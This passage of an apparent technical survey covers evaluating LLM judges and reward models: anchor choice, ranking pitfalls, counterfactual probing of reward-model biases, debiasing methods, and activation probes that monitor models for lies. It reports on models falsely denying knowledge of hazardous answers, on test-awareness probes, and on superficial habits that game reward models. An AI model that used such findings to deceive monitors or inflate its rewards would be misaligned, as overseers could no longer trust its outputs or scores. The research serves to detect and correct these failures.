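Wen and colleagues also found that five responses per prompt gave slightly better predictions than two (correlations of about 0.66 against 0.64 for best-of-n). But extra responses need extra labels, and with a fixed labelling budget the benefit soon faded for best-of-n and was not significant for PPO. The study used one 8-billion-parameter model and a simulated standard, and its reward models differed only in label noise. Real reward models also have systematic faults, so the pattern of ranks is only a reasonable starting guess for a developer.

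### Judges with good scores that choose badly

Developers often check a judge by collecting responses to many prompts and correlating the judge's scores with reference scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why this check can mislead developers who want to use the judge for best-of-n selection.

Suppose all the answers to an easy question deserve about 90 and all the answers to a hard question deserve about 30. A judge that gives every answer to the easy question 90 and every answer to the hard one 30 will have a correlation near 1 with the deserved scores, but it can't pick the best answer to either question. The correlation is high because of the difference between the two questions, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same question.

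Landesberg tested GPT-5, which scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47. After subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation was 0.27. To measure the practical benefit, Landesberg used

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices)

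which is 0% for a judge that picks at random and 100% for one that always picks the best response. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

Much of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. When the top responses tie, the choice between them is random.

Adding an easy foil could have hidden these problems. The dataset also contains a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. Including it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the four serious candidates. Some developers include a few terrible answers as a sanity check, which is fine, but they should leave those results out of the average.

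On a sample of 500 prompts, all five judges tested correlated less with the reference scores within prompts than overall. GPT-5.2 did best, with correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts and a recovery of 69%. Llama 3.3 70B did worst, with correlations of 0.31 overall and 0.23 within prompts and a recovery of 19%. The reference scores came from an earlier evaluation pipeline and are only a proxy for quality, so noise in them may explain part of each judge's shortfall.

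The four main candidates came from several models or system prompts. In ordinary best-of-n selection, all the candidates come from one model and are probably more alike. Landesberg ran a pilot of this kind with 24 prompts, where the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain with so few prompts, but it suggests testing a judge on several samples from the model whose outputs it will choose between.

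### Choosing the anchor

Popular benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with a single anchor and rank the models by how often they beat it. They do this because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, reaching 231 with 22 models. The anchor's answers are the foils for every other model's answers.

A very weak anchor makes a poor foil. Suppose model A beats it on 98% of 500 prompts and model B beats it on 97%. They differ by five prompts, or about 1.0 standard error, which could easily be chance. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these win rates imply that A would beat B about 60% of the time. If the anchor were as strong as B, A would win about 301 of the 500 comparisons against it and B would win about 250, a gap of 51 prompts, or about 3.3 standard errors.

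A very strong anchor can distort a ranking as much as a very weak one. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. They compared each resulting ranking with one based on all 231 pairs of models, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking anchored on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, had a τ of 0.96. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, gave the lowest τ, 0.82, and Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, gave the second lowest, 0.83.

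The strongest model was a bad anchor because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts don't help rank the models that lost. A prompt helps separate two models only if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. This happened in 45% of comparisons with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3-mini, the best of the 22 anchors by this measure.

These shares determine how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. A tester needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3-mini as the anchor (617 / 0.61) and about 1,370 with o3 (617 / 0.45). Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, too few to detect a difference of this size reliably with any of the anchors.

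The choice of anchor had a similar effect to the choice of judge, though developers usually take more care over the judge. When the judges compared all pairs, agreement with Chatbot Arena's human rankings (τ) was 0.18 higher for the best of the five judges than for the worst. Switching from the worst anchor to the best raised agreement by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the following advice:

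1. If the question involves a natural comparison, such as whether a new training method beats the old one, compare those two models directly.
2. With up to three models, compare every pair. For three models this takes no more judgments than comparing each with an outside anchor.
3. For a longer ranking, use similar leaderboards to find a model in the middle of the range, and try it on a few prompts first. Even ten prompts were enough to identify the worst anchors.
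4. Report the share of comparisons that separated the models.

"Middle" is relative to the models being ranked, so an anchor that suited last year's models may be far too weak for this year's.

### Close rivals are harder to rank

The models being ranked can also make a judge look better than it is. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, point out that developers validate judges on models of very different ability but then use those judges to compare near-identical versions of one model. Across all models, the rankings from length-controlled AlpacaEval had a τ of 0.87 with Chatbot Arena's human rankings. For pairs of models less than two points apart on AlpacaEval, a typical gap for a published improvement, τ was 0.20. For Arena-Hard, τ fell from 0.77 to 0.21.

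Some decline is inevitable because small differences are harder to rank, and the human rankings of them are also less certain. But a developer who cites the first figure to support a two-point improvement is relying on much easier comparisons than the one in question. The terrible answers in Landesberg's dataset had the same effect at the level of single responses.

The study also found that a reference model generally worked best when its ability was close to that of the models under test. But if the reference model is a slightly different version of the model being tested, many of their answers will be nearly the same, and the judge may have no sound basis for preferring either.

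### Verdicts that depend on the opponent

Ranking models by wins against an anchor assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the verdicts on a single prompt were non-transitive about 4% of the time for three models of clearly different strength and 8% of the time for three similar ones. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was above 20% in both cases. Part of the cause was that the judges favored answers based on their position, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

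Inconsistencies like these can change a ranking. GPT-4o won 68% of comparisons against Llama 3 70B, and an older version of GPT-4 won 67%. GPT-4o also won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but the older model won 72%. GPT-4o's one-point lead against Llama could be chance, so this is weak evidence of a true reversal, but the size of the gap clearly depended on the opponent.

They propose a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the results into one score per model. Doing unusually well against one opponent then adds little to a model's score. Replacing the single baseline with a tournament raised Kendall's τ with Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.82 to 0.86.

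In a tournament, adding a model to a leaderboard of 64 takes 64 matches instead of one, each over the full set of prompts. The researchers also tested a version that needs fewer matches and works like a binary search. It matches the new model with one near its estimated level, updates the estimate, and repeats. This takes about six matches for 64 models and gave nearly the same results as the full tournament.

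### Comparing two answers or scoring one

Ties between scores did a lot of damage in Landesberg's experiment. Asking GPT-5 to compare responses directly cut its ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. When the scores had tied but the reference hadn't, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often detect a difference that its scores didn't show.

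However, the 7,000 pairs included 500 with the unhelpful response, which inflated recovery. The advantage also disappeared in a stricter test that required the judge to compare all pairs among four candidates and took token use into account. In that test, both judges did better when they scored each response separately.

Direct comparison has another drawback, which Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, call distracted evaluation. They recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then had a language model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, use more words or flatter the user. The rewritten response then won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two directly, but only about 9% of the time when it scored them separately. The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and the larger ones were no more resistant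 on average than the smaller ones.

Some of these reversals may have been justified, because a rewrite can make an open-ended answer clearer. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking judges to assess only whether responses followed formatting instructions. A program had confirmed that both responses in each pair followed all the instructions, so the correct verdict was a tie. Judges gave both responses the same score in 85–93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2–7% when comparing them directly, even though the prompt offered that option.

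A plausible cause of both results is that a direct comparison draws the judge's attention to the differences between the responses. This helps the judge find an error such as a wrong date, but the judge also tends to choose by tone when tone is the only difference.

Neither scoring answers separately nor comparing them directly is safer in general, but a developer can measure the risk of each before choosing. The developer can separately score pairs in which one answer has a known error and count how often the scores wrongly tie. For direct comparison, the developer can use pairs of equally correct answers that differ only in tone or length and count how often the evaluator wrongly picks a winner.

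### Training a judge to find the differences that matter

A judge that compares responses directly might do better if it first sorted the differences into those that should affect the verdict and those that shouldn't. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, trained a generative reward model to do this in four steps:

1. It lists the differences between two responses and labels each one material or immaterial. A material difference affects factual accuracy, the validity of the reasoning or compliance with explicit instructions. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them.
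2. It turns the material differences into criteria for this particular pair.
3. It assesses both responses on each criterion.
4. It weighs the results and names a winner.

A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the worked examples for the first stage of training. When writing the criteria, it received the user's request and the list of differences but not the responses. Otherwise it might have picked a response first and then written criteria to justify that choice.

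The second stage was reinforcement learning, with the reward

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (how fully the stated differences and criteria match a reference list)

The score for the verdict is multiplied by the score for the reasons, so the total is zero if the verdict is wrong or if none of the reasons match the reference list. Only as many of the model's claims count as there are entries in that list, to stop the model from listing dozens of differences in the hope of a match.

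The table compares versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how often each version reached the correct verdict without evidence that matched the reference.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct without matching evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Then rewarded for correct verdicts only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Then rewarded for verdicts and reasons, added together | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 |
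| Then rewarded for verdicts and reasons, multiplied (RightDiff) | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only correct verdicts raised the score on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, and almost doubled the share of verdicts that were right for the wrong reasons. This is probably because the model had learned to rely on superficial cues, which favor the wrong response in RM-Bench's hard pairs. A developer who tested only on RewardBench would have concluded that the change was an improvement.

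Of the evaluators compared, RightDiff had the highest average score across the two benchmarks (81.1), but the commercial judges it beat were from 2024, and the best of them, GPT-4o, scored 79.6. On RewardBench, RightDiff scored lower than most of the others on the easy Chat pairs (89.4%) but higher than all of them on the Chat-Hard pairs (82.6%). It is slower than a reward model that outputs only a number, because it writes out all four steps.

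The larger uncertainty is whether RightDiff finds the differences that matter or the ones that Qwen models treat as important. Qwen3.5-397B supplied the reference lists for training, and another Qwen model reconstructed the human annotators' reasons for a separate test of the judge's explanations. Chen and colleagues discarded examples in which Qwen3.5-397B's verdict disagreed with the original label, but a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a complete list. If Qwen3.5-397B had missed a wrong dose and chosen the right answer for another reason, the dose would not be on the reference list. RightDiff would then get no credit for identifying it, and mentioning it early would use up one of the scored claims.

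## Changing one attribute at a time to probe a reward model

RM-Bench reveals a preference for elaborate style because the responses within its pairs vary in style. A developer can use counterfactual probing to find out whether a reward model also favours another attribute, such as a cheerful tone. A language model rewrites a response to change only its tone, and the reward model scores both versions. The difference between the scores is the effect of tone on that response's score, and the average difference over many responses is the general effect.

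### Why comparing existing responses misleads

Sorting existing responses by the attribute and comparing their average scores takes less work than changing the attribute in each response, but it mixes the attribute's effect with the effects of whatever accompanies it. Suppose a reward model gives two points for a correct answer and nothing for length. If 80% of the long responses in a collection are correct and 50% of the short ones are, the long ones average 1.6 points and the short ones 1.0. The 0.6-point difference looks like an effect of length, but it comes entirely from correctness. Collecting more responses of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

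In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) used ArmoRM, an open reward model, to demonstrate the problem. They drew samples from responses that people had rated for helpfulness and complexity. In each successive sample, they made the helpful responses more likely to be complex. The gap in average score between helpful and unhelpful responses grew, though the reward model never changed. Estimates of helpfulness's effect on the score based on rewriting each response stayed nearly constant.

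### Rewriting twice

A rewrite usually changes more than the developer asked for. GPT-4o, which wrote the rewrites in this study, almost always corrects typos, whatever its instructions. If the original has typos and the rewrite has none, part of the difference in score comes from the reward model scoring correct spelling higher.

RATE corrects for this by rewriting the response a second time to restore the attribute. Suppose a cheerful response scores 5.0, a neutral rewrite of it scores 4.2, and a cheerful rewrite of the neutral version scores 4.5. Comparing the first two scores gives cheerfulness an effect of 0.8. But the responses that scored 5.0 and 4.5 are both cheerful, so rewriting by itself must have lowered the score by 0.5. Comparing the two rewrites gives a corrected effect of 0.3.

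Let R be the reward model's score, Re(y, 1) a rewrite of response y that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. The estimate for one response is

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if the original lacks it

The overall effect is the average over all responses, but the two groups can have quite different averages. A developer who worries that training will make a model too cheerful should look at the second group, because training would add cheerfulness to responses that lack it.

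To see why the correction works, write a response's score as A(w) + B(e). Here w is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if not, and e stands for the incidental features that a rewrite may alter, such as spelling. The original has incidental features e₀, the first rewrite e₁ and the second e₂. For an original with the attribute,

original − first rewrite = A(1) − A(0) + B(e₀) − B(e₁)

second rewrite − first rewrite = A(1) − A(0) + B(e₂) − B(e₁)

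Only A(1) − A(0) is the effect of the attribute. The remaining terms in the second line cancel on average if the rewriter makes the same kinds of incidental change whether it adds or removes the attribute, and if incidental features add the same amount to the score with or without the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is then unbiased and that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n responses. The 0.3 from a single response could still be far off.

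### Tests with a known answer

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They took film reviews, added typos only to those that began with a vowel, and measured the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and this version scored −5.6. The second rewrite, which began with a vowel again and had no typos, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would imply that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly gives zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from average scores and from single rewrites moved further from zero, but RATE's stayed close to zero.

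In another test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that should respond only to a review's sentiment, and measured the effect of length. They changed the mix of reviews until all the positive ones were long and all the negative ones short. Comparing average scores then suggested that length had a large effect. Single rewrites gave an estimate near zero that drifted as the mix changed, while RATE's estimate did not. The second rewrite therefore matters most when the originals contain untidiness that the rewriter removes.

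On real reward models, comparing average scores gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. One of the models was meant to remove biases, including length bias, from another, and RATE suggested that it had improved less than the comparison of averages implied. RATE concludes that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it. This doesn't rule out style bias in general. RM-Bench also compares rewritten versions of the same response, though without a second rewrite, and found large effects of style.

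The second rewrite adds little to the cost. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### When the correction fails

The correction removes changes that both rewrites share, but not changes that the second rewrite undoes. Two of the paper's samples, in which GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a chatbot's reply, show the difference.

| Original reply | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | RATE's effect |
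|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the user means by "task rabbit" | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Lists what a criminal justice degree offers | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.070 |

In the first sample, GPT-4o explained what Task Rabbit is instead of rewriting the request for clarification. Both rewrites contain the explanation, so RATE removes its effect. In the second sample, GPT-4o made the reply negative by saying that the degree is *unable* to do these things, then reversed this in the second rewrite. RATE therefore counts the change in meaning as an effect of sentiment.

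Comparing the original's score with the second rewrite's reveals lasting side effects, such as corrected typos. It would not have caught the problem with the degree, because those two scores are almost the same, so someone also has to read a sample of the first rewrites. Reading them also shows when an attribute makes no sense for a text. When asked for a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

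The correction can also fail when attributes interact. If a reward model penalises length only in badly written text, and the rewriter polishes everything, RATE will find no length penalty, even though one exists for the original responses.

### Choosing attributes from a fixed list

RATE measures an attribute that someone has already chosen. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of attributes such as correctness and clarity. A language model alters the responses in a pair along each attribute, and the researchers check whether the reward model's preference changes. This method explains individual verdicts, whereas RATE gives an average over many responses. The method can't reveal a preference about anything missing from the list.

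### Letting a model propose the attributes

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose the attributes itself. The model reads two responses that a reward model has scored and describes behaviours that might explain the gap, such as "restates the original equation before solving it". A second language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. They rewarded the first model during training for proposals that passed both tests. The table shows the percentage of proposals that passed both on 300 new pairs, for three reward models.

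| Source of the explanation | FsfairX | Skywork-V2 1.7B | RM-Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' fixed list | 21.1 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o, without a list | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| RewardExplainer before this feedback | 32.3 | 27.1 | 38.0 |
| RewardExplainer after this feedback | 48.4 | 41.4 | 42.9 |

The feedback helped, but more than half of the proposals still failed at least one test, though some of those may have been correct. If a behaviour adds e to the score and rewriting itself adds b, then adding the behaviour changes the score by b + e and removing it changes the score by b − e. The proposal passes both tests only if e is larger than the absolute value of b. With the earlier figures, where e is 0.3 and b is −0.5, adding cheerfulness would lower the score by 0.2, so the proposal would fail even though the effect is real. Using both tests does give some protection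 against false explanations, because a rewriter that only polishes the text raises the score even when it is asked to remove the behaviour.

Changing one attribute at a time is less reliable when the rewrite also changes the substance of the response. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the behaviour being tested was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was muddled, and the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, which raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. The addition made the answer clearer as well as more direct. Delaying the answer in the better response lowered its score by only 1.3 points, which is probably closer to the effect of directness. The rewrites in this study averaged above 9 out of 10 for quality, but language models graded them.

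The explainer also can't find a problem that both responses share. One response to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 worked through several steps to v = 24, and another just gave v = 4. The correct answer is −1. The reward model preferred the first response, and all three explanations passed both tests and concerned how that response presented the solution. Because both answers were wrong, the pair couldn't show whether the reward model checks the answer.

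He and colleagues used 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral to identify six habits that can raise a response's score without improving it: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, mentioning extra uses, assertive wording, and precise-sounding uncertainty. They trained the explainer partly on two datasets about known weaknesses of reward models, so the discovery was not entirely open-ended.

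### Searching with the reward model's own scores

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) look for a reward model's errors without naming any attributes. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model to steer a language model towards responses that the reward model will misjudge. To find hard positives, which are acceptable responses with low scores, they start with a language model trained to write preferred responses. At each step, this model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search picks one that keeps the reward low and the text fluent. To find foils, which are bad responses with high scores, they steer a language model trained on reversed preferences towards high rewards.

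REFORM was better than rewriting along listed attributes at finding acceptable responses that the reward model misjudged, but it had no clear advantage for bad responses. This makes sense if failures on acceptable responses depend on quirks of the particular reward model that nobody would think to list.

The search has three limitations. It finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them, as Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge, so someone still has to work out what the examples have in common. It also considers only tokens to which its language models assign high probability, so it will miss failures on text that those models rarely generate. Finally, the label on each response comes from the model that generated it, so a search for acceptable responses with low scores will also turn up responses that deserve low scores. As with mined foils, the most useful examples are among the most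 likely to be mislabelled, and the researchers trained on them without having people check each one.

### Pairing changes that matter with changes that don't

Once a developer knows which attributes a reward model overrates, they can try to correct this by training it on pairs in which the worse response has those attributes. He and colleagues added one of the overrated attributes they had found to each rejected response and left the preferred response unchanged. On RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial features mislead a reward model, accuracy rose by 7.6 points for FsfairX, 8.5 for RM-Mistral and 1.0 for Skywork. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy by 4.6, 6.0 and 0.6 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on targeting those attributes. Because only the rejected responses were rewritten, a reward model could also learn to penalise rewritten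 text, or assertive wording even where it is justified.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, reduce this risk by adding pairs that should tie. Their method, Crome, has three steps:

1. A language model lists the qualities that a good answer to the question needs, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities. The pair gets an ordinary label, with the better version preferred.
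3. The researchers take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so the pair gets the label "tie", however much the answers differ in length or style.

For a tie with a score gap of d, the training loss is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where σ(d) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of d

This is smallest, at about 0.69, when the gap is zero, and rises to 1.13 at a gap of two points in either direction.

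When trained from Gemma 2 9B, a version of Crome that compares two responses directly scored 87.8 on RewardBench. Ordinary training scored 81.2, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, scored 82.5. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety (87.1 against 74.7) and reasoning (94.4 against 87.3). On the Chat-Hard pairs, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons across starting models and types of reward model.

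Every version of Crome trained with tied pairs did better than one trained only on changes in quality. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, which tests reward models on responses altered in ways that should not affect the verdict, the best ties came from rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style.

Crome relies on a language model to list the qualities, though nobody has to list the misleading features. If the list for a question about medicines includes accuracy and clarity but omits drug interactions, step 2 will produce no pairs about interactions. Earlier work on counterfactually augmented data found that training on edits can weaken a model's use of whatever the edits leave out.

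### Giving suspect pairs less weight

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use rewrites to decide how much a reward model should learn from each existing pair. Fixed rules alter the preferred response by removing formatting, shortening it, neutralising its tone or cutting repetition. The method then calculates two measures from the margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's:

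- The margin change is |m − m′|, where m is the original margin and m′ the margin after the rewrite.
- The preference flip is 1 if m′ is negative, meaning that the rejected response now scores higher, and 0 otherwise.

The pair's sensitivity s is the average margin change over its rewrites plus a constant times the share of rewrites that flip the preference. The pair's weight in training is the larger of 0.1 and 1 − s.

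Suppose the preferred response scores 3.0 and the rejected one 2.6, and removing bullet points lowers the first score to 2.4. The margin falls from 0.4 to −0.2, a change of 0.6, and the preference flips. If a flip adds 0.2 to the sensitivity, the total is 0.8 and the pair gets a fifth of its normal weight.

The sensitivity has to be recalculated as the reward model changes. When Liu and colleagues calculated it only once, before training, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs was 38.5%, lower than the 41.3% from ordinary training. Recalculating it throughout training raised accuracy to 50.0% and took about 12% more computation. Also training directly on the rewritten pairs made the results slightly worse.

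The rules can let a rewrite drop important information. For mathematics and code, a rewrite must keep every number in the original. For other responses, it only has to share 55% of the original's tokens, so a rewritten answer about medicines could lose the dose and still pass. The reward model's score should then change, but the method would still reduce the pair's weight as if the pair encouraged a shortcut.

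### Finding the training pairs behind a bias

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, also reweight training pairs, but they measure the bias on a benchmark instead of rewriting the training responses. They use susceptibilities, each of which is the predicted change in the reward model's loss on some test when one training pair gets slightly more weight.

To estimate it, they sample many slightly altered versions of a trained reward model that still fit the training data fairly well. They record each version's loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard pairs. The susceptibility is

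−Cov(loss on the test, loss on the training pair − average training loss)

If the loss on a training pair tends to fall when the loss on the hard pairs falls, giving that pair more weight should help on the hard pairs. The researchers then solve for the weights that should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones, and train a new reward model with those weights. They swap the labels of the 5.3% of pairs that get negative weights.

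The table shows accuracy for both reweighting methods. They used different training data and starting models, so each method's accuracy is comparable only with that of ordinary training on the same starting model.

| Starting model and training | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 66.1 |
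| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, susceptibilities (3 targets) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, susceptibilities (15 targets) | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the susceptibility method raised accuracy by 14.2 points on the hard pairs and lowered it by 14.0 on the easy ones. A model that relies less on style should lose some accuracy on the easy pairs. But accuracy on the normal pairs also fell slightly, so the new model had not got better at recognising correct answers.

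There was also a serious side effect, as accuracy on the easy pairs in which the foil is a needless refusal fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a response at least twice as long. A reward model trained on these pairs learns not to favour needless refusals but also learns to favour length, so the pairs had received an average weight of only 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the fall from 44 points to 13 and preserved the gain on the hard pairs. Setting fifteen separate targets, one for each combination of prompt type and difficulty level, avoided most of the side effect but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

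Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, but other models can reuse the weights. With three targets, the weights raised accuracy on the hard pairs by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Whether the gains extend to attributes nobody listed

Gains on RM-Bench's hard pairs are weak evidence that either reweighting method improves robustness more widely. The pairs vary length and formatting, which DynaCF's rules also alter, and the susceptibility method took its targets from RM-Bench itself. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, DynaCF gained 2.6 points with the smaller model and 0.1 with the larger, while the susceptibility method lost points with both sets of targets. Wang and colleagues had consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so it was not a fully independent check.

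The same question applies to methods that correct the reward model's internal activity instead of its training data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five features (length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text) and says it is unclear how well the method would work on others.

Crome and REFORM provide better evidence, because their developers tested them on alterations that they had not specified in training. Crome beat RRM on 21 of reWordBench's 23 alterations, but it already had much of this lead before the alterations. In a version of the experiment where Gemma 3 27B wrote the rewrites, Crome was more robust than ordinary training but barely more robust than RRM. The alterations lowered scores by 20.6 points with ordinary training, 17.9 with RRM and 17.3 with Crome.

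Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on responses with added padding, repeated phrases, misspelled harmful words and capitalised harmful words. Its accuracy generally fell less than that of ordinary training or RRM, except when harmful words were capitalised. On unaltered pairs it lost 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other, too little to distinguish from chance with 512 test pairs each. These alterations are all superficial, so neither study shows whether the gains would extend to, say, a preference for answers that agree with the user.

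A developer can test this directly by leaving some known attributes out of training. For a reward model that scores answers about medicines, the developer might measure ten attributes with double rewrites, train against eight of them, and then measure all ten again. The two left out should have little to do with the other eight. If training targets bullet points, for example, a smaller effect of numbered lists on the score would be weak evidence that the model had also stopped rewarding flattery.

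## Choosing contrast examples for lie detectors and reasoning monitors

Reward models and judges assess text. A monitor can also use the activations of the model that wrote the text, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it reads and writes. Developers hope to use these activations to detect lies that read just like honest answers. They train such a monitor on examples of lying and honest behaviour, so what it detects depends on how the two sets differ.

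### Linear probes

At a given layer, the activations for one token form a list of several thousand numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·h. Geometrically, h is a point and w is a direction, and the score measures how far the point lies in that direction. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The simplest way to choose the direction is to subtract one average from another:

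w = (average activations over the lies) − (average activations over the honest responses)

The same recipe can be used for distinctions other than lying. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses it to tell rhetorical questions from requests for information. Anything the two sets of examples share cancels out, as it does in a reward model's score gap, so the direction reflects every difference between them, including unintended ones.

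Suppose that lying moves the activations by 1 unit along one axis, and that denying knowledge ("I don't know") moves them by 2 units along another. If 90% of the lies and 10% of the honest responses are denials, the average lie and the average honest response differ by 1 on the first axis and by 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 on the second. A detector that uses these differences as weights gives an honest denial a score of 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, but gives a lie that isn't a denial a score of only 1. If both sets contain the same share of denials, the difference on the second axis is zero, and denials no longer affect the score.

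Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrapped identical tasks in prompts that either announced a test or suggested ordinary use, then used them to build probe directions meant to show whether a model detects that it is being tested. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With different wordings, the similarity was 0.3749.

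Developers often instead use logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the two sets. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that a trained probe gives the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, while the difference of averages gives the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. The description of the difference of averages assumes that everything else varies independently of the concept, as in a balanced contrast set. Logistic regression also needs balanced examples, because it will give weight to denials if they separate the sets well.

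### Lies in the same words as honest answers

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in the dataset were denials of knowledge that the model had shown elsewhere. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge was enough to reach an AUC of 0.916. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

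The researchers built mean-difference directions by having the model play deceptive and honest characters. They tested these directions only on replies that read "I do not know the answer" (78 lies and 112 honest replies). On Llama, the directions did no better than random ones could.

They also built a direction that the wording of the reply could not affect, by placing the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. The denial was false only in the first group. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. But a text classifier could tell the two groups of questions apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly reflect differences between the questions.

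A blind baseline of this kind is a better reference than chance. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, the best probe scored 0.97, only 17 points above a baseline that used surface features alone.

### Instruction pairs

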